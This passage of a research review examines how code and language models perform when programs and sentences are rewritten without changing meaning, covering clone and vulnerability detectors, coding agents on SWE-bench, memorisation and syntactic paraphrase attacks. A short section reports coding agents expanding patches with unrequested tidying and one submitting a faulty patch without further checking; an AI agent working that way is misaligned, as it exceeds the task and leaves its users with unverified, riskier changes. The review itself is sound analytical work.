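Jev benefits most from a new threshold, which would raise its F1 on rewritten BigCloneBench pairs from 38.4% to 78.4%. Its low F1 comes from the 0.5 threshold, which was a bad fit for that dataset's labels even before the rewriting. Jev scored only 39.7% on the original pairs, and rewriting them hardly changed its AUC.

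### Do trees and graphs help?

Tree-based detectors score higher than token-based ones after syntax edits on OJClone, but this advantage nearly disappears on Google Code Jam. On OJClone, the three tree-based detectors with results score 74% to 90% after the edits, and the four token-based ones score 7% to 68%. On Google Code Jam, the ranges are 8% to 29% for tree-based detectors and 2% to 20% for token-based ones. FA-AST, which adds graph edges to a tree, does best of the ten detectors there but still loses more than half its score. BigCloneBench can't be used for this comparison because the detectors' test sets differ too much. About 80% of ASTNN's pairs are clones, compared with about 14% of FA-AST's.

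CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT can be compared more closely, since both are pretrained models of code and were tested on the same pairs. GraphCodeBERT, which also takes data flow as input, loses less than CodeBERT on BigCloneBench (11.0 points against 15.5) and OJClone (34.4 against 46.8), but more on Google Code Jam (83.1 against 74.2).

Unsurprisingly, trees give little protection. Parsing removes spacing and comments, but the SCT rules change names, expressions, statements and control structures, all of which are in the tree. Detectors that read the same kind of input also have different weaknesses. Mamba, CC2Vec and CodeBERT all read tokens, but on Google Code Jam the most damaging edits are to constants for Mamba, ordinary statements for CC2Vec and loops for CodeBERT.

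CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT truncate each program after roughly 400 tokens. On Google Code Jam, rewriting pushed about half the programs over that limit. CodeBERT's prediction changed for 15.8% of the clones that crossed the limit and 8.8% of similar clones that stayed under it, so truncation explains only some of the failures.

ASTNN and xASTNN process programs in batches and pad the shorter ones to match the longest, and this padding affects the result. When Xu and colleagues gave ASTNN one pair at a time, its F1 on the original BigCloneBench pairs dropped from 95.9% to 88.8%, close to the score for always answering "clone".

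### Detecting vulnerabilities in rewritten functions

Vulnerability detectors classify a single piece of code, and rewriting affects some of them much less. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 18 models on C and C++ functions and tested some of the better ones with four rewrite rules. Applying each rule at one site at a time turned 23,144 functions into 48,182 variants.

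Splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered performance by an average of 1.3%. Negating a condition and swapping its branches, which is also one of the rules for `f`, lowered it by 15.8%. The researchers suggest that the swap moves related lines further apart and makes the flow of data harder to follow. Some of the drop could also come from the test set. Each suitable site in a function produces one variant, so functions without any are left out and long functions make up a larger share of the rewritten set.

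UniXcoder, a small model with 125 million parameters, lost only 0.1% on average. Li, Qi and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining, which teaches it to represent different views of the same code similarly, but they did not test this explanation.

UniXcoder was stable but not especially accurate. It flagged 78% of the vulnerable functions and correctly classified 72% of the safe ones. Since only 3% of the functions were vulnerable, about 92% of those it flagged were safe. The test also made only one edit per variant, compared with dozens in the clone study, so the 0.1% does not show that UniXcoder would be stable under all 51 SCT rules.

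Clone detection and vulnerability detection also differ in how much they depend on names. In one example from Xu and colleagues, renaming 15 identifiers in a program made CodeBERT reject all 21 clone pairs it had correctly recognised. When Li, Qi and colleagues replaced every variable, parameter and string with a label such as `VAR0`, the average of the detection rates for vulnerable and safe functions fell by only one percentage point. A likely reason is that a clone detector compares two texts, and rewriting one removes words they share, while a vulnerability detector can still look for a missing bounds check whatever the variables are called.

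That small average combines two opposite changes, as the models raised fewer false alarms on the relabelled code but missed more vulnerabilities. Familiar formatting also mattered, since PDBERT, the best of the small models, lost about 6.9% when tested without the line breaks it had seen in training.

### Large language models as vulnerability detectors

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also checked whether ten language models identified the actual cause of a vulnerability, since a detector can be right for the wrong reason. They rewrote 100 small test programs with 26 kinds of transformation. With a basic prompt, the average F1 for correctly explained answers fell from 53.5% to 26.8%. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, it fell from 62.0% to 47.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69.1% to 22.9% with the basic prompt, but only from 96.0% to 80.0% with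 the more specific one. The rewriting evidently made it harder for the models to work out what to look for, and naming the flaw type made up for much of that.

Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 51.5% to 57.8% with the specific prompt. Lu and colleagues found that it recognised the inserted transformations as such. It also reported flaws more often, and its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%.

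Such improvements are not unusual. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, tested 15 language models on code disguised in 19 ways and found that some disguises helped detection by removing misleading clues. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were the least stable. Fine-tuning does not reliably fix this instability. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), models trained to give a verdict without explaining it scored well on standard data, but did noticeably worse after semantics-preserving rewrites and often raised false alarms about code that had already been fixed.

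Newer models are far better at finding vulnerabilities in code rewritten to fool older ones. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tests models on vulnerable code that an earlier attack had rewritten to fool GPT-4. Without a hint, GPT-4 found 12.0% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.4 found 88.7%. These figures do not count false alarms, and nobody had searched for rewrites that fool GPT-5.4.

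On harder tasks, current models still do much worse when programs are rewritten. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find a vulnerability in a whole C or C++ project and write an input that triggers it. The agents could read the code but not run it. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate was 32.8% on the original projects, 26.9% under six standard rewrites, such as renaming and adding dead code, and 19.1% under 21 "natural" rewrites based on changes developers often make, such as moving repeated statements into a helper function. Claude Mythos 5.2's success rate fell by more than half under the natural rewrites.

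A language model made the natural changes, rather than rewrite rules with fixed side conditions. Zhu and colleagues checked the rewritten programs with each project's own tests and with inputs collected over 48 hours of automated testing, and confirmed that the original attack still worked. They inspected 63 rewritten versions by hand and found that five handled null values differently.

The sample of projects was small. Most of the success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about ten tasks with three attempts each. The researchers also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve, which could exaggerate its drop from 63.3% to 36.8%. However, its success rate fell by a similar amount on eight randomly chosen tasks, from 66.7% to 36.6%.

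As in the clone study, the size of an edit did not reliably predict its effect. The most damaging edit, which replaced raw pointers with objects that free their own memory, changed a median of 368 lines and cut the agents' success rates by an average of 62% from their original levels. Renaming parts of the code while keeping the old names as aliases changed 7,215 lines but did less harm. The same edit could also help one agent and hurt another. Adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63.3% to 30.0%.

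## Code-writing models and coding agents tested on rewritten programs

When a model writes code, a tester usually has to run the result to find out whether it is right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, built an early robustness test of this kind. Each prompt contains a function's name and a description of what the function should do. To give the tree edits something to work on, the researchers added the first half of a reference solution and asked the model to write the rest. For the example function `f`, with its comparison swapped, the prompt might be:

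```python
def f(a, b):
    """Return a + b if a is positive, otherwise b."""
    if 0 < a:
        return a + b
```

Other rules convert loops, insert dead code or rename variables, and the tests also include surface edits such as typos in the description. For each rule, Wang and colleagues draw several random versions of a prompt and count the prompt as solved only if the model solves every version. If the model's output is random, chance alone can lower this score. A model that solves each version 90% of the time will solve all five of five versions only 59% of the time, even if the edits make no difference.

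The models tested (CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J) were most sensitive to the syntax edits. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) found that most open models of the time were no better at recognising equivalent programs than metrics that compare text. Both findings are now mainly of historical interest.

### Predicting what a program returns

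Another way to test a model is to ask what a program returns. For `f`, the model might have to complete `assert f(1, 2) == ??` with 3. Scoring is easy because semantics-preserving edits don't change the answer. Two recent studies do this with CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions with inputs.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on two kinds of rewritten program. For the first, they swapped operands, swapped branches, converted loops or inserted dead code. For the second, they replaced all the identifiers with names from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

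| Model | Original | Structure changed | Names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.9 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Six of the 14 models did significantly worse after the structural edits, and six did significantly worse after the renaming. GPT-5.2 lost far more than any other model, but other results in the same study suggest that rewriting the code was not the real problem:

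| What changed | GPT-5.2, % correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 |
| Only the input values | 79.6 |
| Only the program's structure | 76.4 |
| Only the names | 75.8 |
| Only the instructions to the model | 76.2 |

The new instructions were to track types carefully and report any exception the program would raise. They lowered GPT-5.2's score on the unedited programs about as much as the tree edits had. Only a small part of this drop came from predicting exceptions that did not occur. GPT-5.2 evidently did unusually well on the original benchmark questions in their original wording. It may have memorised them, although Spiess and colleagues did not test this. Whatever the cause, 76% may be a better estimate of its ability on this task than 99%, in which case the edits themselves did little harm.

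Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, report even larger losses. They tested nine models on CRUXEval and on 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Each rewritten program contained one edit. These are the percentages of correct answers on LiveCodeBench for three of the models:

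| Edit | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Rename | 76.6 | 98.5 | 68.1 |
| Swap the sides of a comparison | 58.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 |
| Swap the branches of a conditional | 50.7 | 78.3 | 71.4 |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | 49.1 | 72.4 | 55.3 |
| Unroll the end of a loop | 18.4 | 29.0 | 29.6 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with losses of up to 70 points. But the tables do not show how many programs each edit could be applied to. A program without a suitable loop has no unrolled version, and if such programs count as failures, no model can score higher than the share of programs that can be unrolled. The results look consistent with this. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 differ by up to 30 points on the other edits but have almost the same score after unrolling, as would happen if both had reached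 that limit. Renaming, which is possible in nearly any program, is also the only edit that didn't lower most models' scores. The 70-point loss is therefore probably due more to a lack of suitable loops in the test programs than to fragility in the models.

The two studies also found different effects from renaming. On CRUXEval, GPT-5.2 lost 23.5 points in one and gained 1.0 point in the other. Spiess and colleagues changed every name and asked for the answer alone, in a single attempt. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked the model to explain its reasoning and let it retry wrong answers for up to five rounds. Their examples also change only one name. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so neither number is a general measure of how much GPT-5.2 depends on names.

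### Why one run is not enough

A coding agent is a language model working inside a framework that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Mahmud and colleagues used VDL, their language for describing random rewrites, to test agents on real bug reports from open-source projects, rewriting only the Python code in each project. They combined two frameworks with four models:

- **Frameworks:** mini-SWE agent, which has a single agent and only a command line, and OpenCode, which has more tools and can pass work to subagents.
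- **Models:** Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5.

Of the 54 tasks, 28 came from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. The researchers chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, since they could not measure a drop in performance on a task that no agent can solve.

The same agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time, whether or not the code has been rewritten. If a tester runs it once on each version, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it will fix the original and fail on the rewritten code. The tester might then blame the rewrite, even though it did not change the agent's success rate.

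Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent on each task 20 times with the original repository and 20 times with rewritten ones, for 17,280 runs in total (54 tasks × 8 agents × 40 runs). In a typical rewritten version, the transformations targeted about 7% of the source lines.

Each of the 20 rewritten runs used a new random version. Running the agent several times on each of a few versions might seem more reliable, but Mahmud and colleagues prove that it gives a less precise average. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

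```
(K · σ² + ν) / R
```

Here σ² is the variance of the agent's success probability across versions, and ν is the average variance of a single run's outcome on a given version. Suppose that an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the versions and 50% of the time on the other half. Then σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. With 20 runs in total, the standard error depends on how the tester divides them:

| Versions | Runs on each | Standard error of the success rate |
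|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 points |
| 4 | 5 | 14 points |
| 1 | 20 | 22 points |

A tester who uses each version only once can't tell whether a few versions are especially difficult or the failures happened by chance across all of them.

### Small losses and higher costs

The agents fixed fewer bugs in the rewritten code in 13 of the 16 combinations of framework, model and benchmark, and the loss was statistically significant in six. If the edits had no effect, only about one of the 16 confidence intervals should exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain all six. These intervals are approximate, however. Mahmud and colleagues also calculate a more conservative margin of 7 to 8 points, which holds exactly at any sample size and is larger than any loss they found.

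Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Benchmark | Framework | Success on original code | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 |

The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Opus lost only 1.8 points with the same agent on SWE-bench Verified, and with OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro it lost the least of the four models. Qwen's loss on SWE-bench Verified also varied with the agent. It lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, and 5.2 points with OpenCode, the most.

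Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, framework and codebase, and that no ranking of the models holds across frameworks and codebases. Some of the changes in ranking could be noise, because many of the differences are only a few points and the reported intervals are for each model's loss relative to zero, not relative to other models' losses. Either way, a robustness score from one framework and benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a model to use elsewhere.

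The losses were also concentrated in a few tasks. Three tasks account for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point loss. But with only 20 runs per condition, a change in a single task's success rate is significant only if it is at least about 25 points. Significant changes occurred in 14 of the 432 combinations of task and agent, no more than chance alone could produce. Some of the large changes were improvements. MiniMax with OpenCode succeeded 55 percentage points more often on a task from Seaborn, a plotting library, after the rewriting. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a small average loss than of which tasks are fragile.

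The edits affected costs more consistently than success rates. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of successful runs rose for all eight agents, by as much as 23.0%, while the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. The agents were mostly reading more text at each step. Opus with mini-SWE agent took 19.8% fewer steps on the rewritten code, but it wrote so much more at each step that its costs still rose by 4.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose for all four models with OpenCode but hardly changed with mini-SWE agent.

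### How agents went wrong

Mahmud and colleagues read the full records of 20 runs to find out why agents struggled. Some agents had trouble finding the right code. On a task from Open Library, Opus searched for a term from the bug report and was misled by several unused strings that the generator had added as decoys. Others spent effort tidying the code. On a task from qutebrowser, a web browser, Opus simplified strange conditions and included these changes in its final patch, which made the patch larger and more likely to break something.

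In one case, Kimi made a change to pytest, a testing tool, and a test then failed near a log message that the generator had split into two strings. Kimi wrongly blamed the split string for the failure and submitted its faulty patch without looking further.

Some agents removed the edits. MiniMax checked the history of the qutebrowser repository, found that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version. This was sensible, but it meant that the agent no longer had to work with the rewritten code. A developer whose own code looks like this would have no cleaner version to restore, so the experiment may somewhat understate the loss on such code.

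### Have the models memorised the repositories?

SWE-bench tasks come from popular open-source projects, so a model may have seen the code, the bug report and even the fix during training. Rewriting the repository could then lower the model's score by making them harder to recall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first showed models small parts of each bug report, without the code, and had people check whether the models produced details missing from those parts. Every model showed clear signs of memorisation on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and could recall specific parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

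The researchers then changed the tasks in four ways. They reworded the bug report, replaced the project's own names and file paths, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code close to the fix. The last two changes affected only code related to the reference fix, and the project's tests had to give the same results as before.

The renaming takes names from the syntax trees and replaces each part of a name consistently. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The files themselves keep their original names. A translator shows the agent the new names and converts its commands back to the original names before running them.

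All the agents used mini-SWE agent. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Bug report reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names and paths replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the fix rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
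| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Replacing names lowered scores the most. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% when the researchers made all four changes. They tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its 14.4-point loss is not comparable with the other models' losses.

With all four changes, the agents' average number of actions also rose by 62% to 116%. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in most detail, more than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and understanding code, not changing or testing it. One agent produced the same patch for a Django bug in both versions of the repository, but it took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the changed one. In the original, it found the right file almost immediately by searching for a familiar Django method name.

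Names also carry information, so these results do not by themselves prove memorisation. `QuerySet` suggests database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. A programmer who had never seen Django would also find the renamed version harder to understand.

Chen and colleagues address this by testing GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. The new names should be just as misleading in these tasks, but the model could not have memorised the fixes. It solved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the changes. With the changes, it took 8% more actions, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified.

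This supports the memorisation explanation, but it is a small test of one model. A score of 17.27% means 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks after the changes. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which a test this small could easily miss. The much smaller rise in the number of actions is stronger evidence, although the newer tasks were also harder and may differ in other ways. Familiarity with well-known repositories probably explains a substantial part of the loss from renaming, but the data do not show how much.

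Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the losses that Mahmud and colleagues found. Their transformations do not change the names of existing functions, classes and files, so an agent could still recognise a familiar project. The average loss was also larger on SWE-bench Pro, which is meant to reduce memorisation, than on SWE-bench Verified. The decoys and misleading failures in the agents' records suggest that the transformations also make ordinary work harder for the agents.

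OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than those in these experiments. The vulnerability tests by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, included some later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and found much larger losses. Part of the difference may be that the agents in those tests could not run the code, whereas an agent fixing a bug can run tests and correct a misunderstanding. The tasks and edits were also different. Still, these results give no reason to assume that the problem disappears in stronger models.

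### What models represent when names change

If a model gives a wrong answer after a renaming, it may have lost track of what the variable does, or it may have understood the variable and gone wrong later. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for evidence inside the models. They used a list of 11 roles that variables commonly play in programs, such as these three:

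```python
i = i + 3            # stepper: moves through predictable values
total = total + x    # gatherer: accumulates values

if x < best:         # most-wanted holder: keeps the best value so far
    best = x
```

The researchers trained probes on five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. These probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect whether a variable has a given role. On pairs of similar variables where only one had the role, the probes reached an AUC of about 0.91.

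When they then gave the variables neutral names, the probes' AUC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 0.88 on the pairs used for this test. The AUC of a classifier given only the variable's name fell from 0.60 to 0.49, no better than guessing. So most of what the probes detected did not depend on the variable's own name. The test was fairly mild, because the comments and all other names stayed the same, whereas Spiess and colleagues replaced every identifier in a program.

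A harder test changed what the variable did but left the rest of the code much the same. The probes scored the original higher for the role than the edited version in 81% to 88% of cases. A classifier based on the text of the code did so in 75%, so surface patterns explain a good part of this result. When used for yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables. They evidently detected a mixture of what the variable did and what code with that role usually looks like.

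A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Vasson and colleagues altered the activations associated with a role while three of the models wrote short programs. This often changed the variables' roles, but it usually broke the program too. Role changes in programs that still passed their tests were not clearly more common than when the researchers altered activations in random directions. These models retain information about a variable's role when its name changes, but it is unclear how much they rely on it when writing code.

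## Sentences and formulas rewritten through their parse trees

English has many pairs of sentence structures that express nearly the same thing. "The movie bored critics", for example, has the passive form "critics were bored by the movie". Turning one into the other is a rewrite rule on the dependency tree, much like the rules for code:

```
pattern          a verb with a subject and a direct object
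replacement      object + "be" + past participle + "by" + subject
side condition   the subject is not "it", and the verb is not "have"
```

The condition on "have" prevents sentences such as "a plot is had by the film". Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, use this rule and seven others to test language models. The eight rules form four pairs of opposites:

| Edit | One form | Other form |
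|---|---|---|
| Passive | The movie bored critics. | Critics were bored by the movie. |
| Extraposition (moving a clause to the end) | That she won surprised everyone. | It surprised everyone that she won. |
| Wh-movement (moving a question word to the front) | You saw which film? | Which film did you see? |
| Dative alternation | She sent him the script. | She sent the script to him. |

### Where sentence edits go wrong

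A programming language's grammar determines the syntax tree of every valid program. For English, a parser has to predict the tree from patterns in sentences that people have annotated, and it sometimes gets the tree wrong. These two sentences look alike but have different structures:

```
critics watched [the film with subtitles]
critics watched [the film] [with friends]
```

If the parser attaches "with friends" to "the film" in "critics watched the film with friends", the passive comes out as "the film with friends was watched by critics", where "with friends" wrongly describes the film. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025), which presents a way to make a language model's output follow a chosen syntax tree, describes natural-language syntax as ambiguous and harder to analyse than that of programming languages.

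A correct tree doesn't guarantee a safe edit. "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" is true even if each person speaks a different pair, but many readers would take "two languages are spoken by everyone in the room" to mean that they all speak the same two. Linguists call this a difference of scope, and the conditions for the passive rule don't prevent it. Other edits keep the meaning but sound odd, such as "her mother is resembled by Anna". Even a natural passive shifts the emphasis, which matters if the task is to judge tone or style.

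Some conditions are too loose to guarantee a grammatical result. The rule that reverses extraposition requires only that the subject be "it" and that the verb have a clause as its complement. "It seems that John is honest" meets both conditions, but the rule turns it into "that John is honest seems". A language model prompted to keep the sentence grammatical may avoid this mistake, but only by making some other change or none.

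In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a set of sentence transformations to study how language models learn structure. One of their examples of extraposition turns "The book on the table disappeared" into "The book disappeared on the table". The phrase "on the table" identifies the book in the first sentence but gives the location of the disappearance in the second. Turning the second sentence into a question then produced the ungrammatical "Did the book disappeared on the table?"

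They also trained Llama-3-8B to make the edits. It produced exactly the expected sentence for 96.4% of single edits, but for less than 9% of the two-edit combinations not in its training data. Exact matching can reject correct sentences that are worded differently, but the gap suggests that chains of edits need particular care.

Another reason to avoid chains is that small shifts in meaning add up, so having nearly the same meaning, unlike exact equivalence between programs, is not transitive. Kostić and colleagues apply only one rule to each sentence. Zhang and colleagues' certified edits on film reviews avoid most of these problems because they delete, repeat or replace single words, which leaves the sentence's structure almost intact.

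### Asking for a paraphrase with a given structure

An older approach specifies the structure of the new sentence instead of an edit to the old one. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to paraphrase a sentence to match a requested constituency tree. Their training data was drawn from more than 50 million paraphrases, made by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech-English corpus into English and pairing the translations with the English half. A parser labelled the structure of each sentence, with some errors.

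Writing out a full tree would be tedious, so the user specifies only its top two levels. For "She drove home", these are a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands this outline into a full tree, which guides the paraphrasing network. Only 51.6% of the resulting sentences matched the requested outline.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 paraphrases. They rated 62.3% as grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases, and 18.3% as not paraphrases at all. In one published example, a sentence telling someone that they "seem to be an excellent burglar" became a prediction that they will "be a great thief".

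Iyyer and colleagues used the system to attack two small LSTM classifiers, one for sentiment and one for whether one sentence follows from another. They requested paraphrases in ten randomly chosen structures for each sentence and counted an attack as successful if any of them changed a correct answer. These attacks succeeded on many more sentences than ordinary back-translation did. But if all ten outputs passed the system's automatic filter, and each had an independent 18.3% chance of not being a paraphrase, the chance of at least one bad paraphrase in the set would be 87%. A successful attack is therefore weak evidence against a classifier until a person has checked the sentence that changed its answer.

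### Synonyms and sentence structure in 23 language models

Kostić and colleagues' program parses each sentence, lists the rules whose conditions the tree meets, and picks one at random. Llama-3.3-70B then receives the sentence, the chosen rule and the phrases involved, and writes a new version, changing only the main clause. For comparison, the same model also made a surface edit of each text by substituting synonyms throughout.

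They tested 23 models with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage from Wikipedia. AMEGA asks for free-form answers about medical cases, which another language model scores against clinical guidelines. The average losses were:

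| Benchmark | Measure | Structure changed | Synonyms substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in percentage points | 1.64 | 7.72 |
| SQuAD | F1, in percentage points | 2.72 | 3.38 |
| AMEGA | Points out of 50 | 0.54 | 1.25 |

The structural edits caused a statistically significant loss on MMLU for 19 of the 23 models, but never more than 2.4 points. Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammatical structure. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) addresses a similar concern by giving language models the parse tree as an additional input.

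### Did the synonyms change the questions?

The gap on MMLU may be partly due to damage to the questions. Kostić and colleagues give the example of a question about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The structural edit makes the question passive and leaves the options unchanged. The synonym edit changes five words in the question and rewrites all four options, turning the correct one into "Ladder of necessities".

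The language model replaced "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities", despite instructions to preserve technical terms. A student who had learned the original name could probably still work out the answer, but the question is now different and harder.

The SQuAD results also suggest that synonym edits lowered MMLU scores partly by changing the answers. On SQuAD, where these edits had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, the F1 loss from synonyms was only 1.2 times the loss from structural edits, compared with 4.7 times on MMLU. On exact match, a stricter measure than F1, the ratio was about 1.6. The comparison is imperfect because a model can find an answer in a passage without knowing the subject, whereas MMLU mostly tests what the model already knows.

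Another clue is how the losses varied between models. If the synonyms made a fixed share of the MMLU questions unanswerable and the models guessed on those, each model would lose the same share of its score above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The 21 models that scored clearly above 25% lost between 15% and 24% of that margin. The three most accurate models, from three different developers, lost 15% or 16%.

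If the synonyms ruined about 15% of the questions, that alone would explain why those three models lost around nine points. The losses could also arise if every question was still fair but all three models handled unfamiliar wording poorly. Only people checking the rewritten questions could distinguish these explanations, and Kostić and colleagues report no such check.

The amount of rewriting differed too. The synonym edits could change words anywhere in a question, while the structural edits made at most one change per sentence and none where no rule applied. Kostić and colleagues don't report how many questions the structural edits changed. If many stayed the same, the average of 1.64 points understates the effect on those that did change, but parser errors and changes in meaning would inflate the average. The results are good evidence that one grammatical rearrangement per sentence does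 little harm to most models, but weaker evidence that words matter nearly five times as much as structure.

They also found that larger models lost more on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. The margin above guessing helps explain this, because the smallest models had little margin to lose. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 25.7% on the original questions and lost 0.9 points. As a share of that margin, the most accurate models' losses were among the smallest. On SQuAD, where this problem doesn't arise, larger models tended to lose less under both kinds of edit.

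Kostić and colleagues also warn that rewriting makes leaderboards unstable. Model rankings hardly changed on MMLU but changed more on SQuAD and AMEGA. On SQuAD, many neighbouring models were less than a point apart on a sample of 1,000 questions, so some reordering would be likely even if the models were equally robust.

### Patterns of word classes

A model could also learn false associations between grammar and topic from its training data. If most geography questions had the same grammatical form, the model might learn to treat any question of that form as one about geography. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this using what they call syntactic templates, which are common sequences of part-of-speech tags such as "adverb, verb, noun".

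The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or which genre a work belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own tag sequence. The wording was vague so that it gave no hint of the subject. For instance, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They tested the models on the same kinds of fact, using either the usual tag sequence or one from another subject area.

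The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with the usual sequence and then with the other one. Each row is a different way of wording the prompt:

| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words with the same tags | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
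| Paraphrase with different tags | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

The first row shows that the models had associated each kind of fact with a form of sentence. Putting a fact into a form from another subject area lowered scores by 41 to 54 points, even though the models had seen both forms in training. The antonyms should have made the original answers wrong or meaningless, but the models still gave those answers at least 90% of the time.

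Scores fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the same tag sequence, which suggests that the sequence alone didn't trigger the answers. Shaib and colleagues propose that a model relying on syntax will do well with both antonyms and random words, and that one relying on particular words will do badly with both. OLMo-2 did well with antonyms and badly with random words, so it probably relied on a mixture of tags and words.

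This training data was also designed to link form and subject perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn such a link, but not how often models do so from ordinary text. To find out, Shaib and colleagues tested existing models on tasks from a public instruction-tuning dataset. On a sentiment task with words in the prompt replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with "in-domain" templates and 48% with "cross-domain" ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

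Here, a template counted as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. A prompt that the model has just answered correctly is likely to succeed again with a few synonyms, whatever the reason for the first success, so a gap between the two groups would appear even without any link between syntax and subject. Many of the scores are simple fractions such as 4/9 or 7/8, which suggests that some groups contained fewer than ten prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on this dataset.

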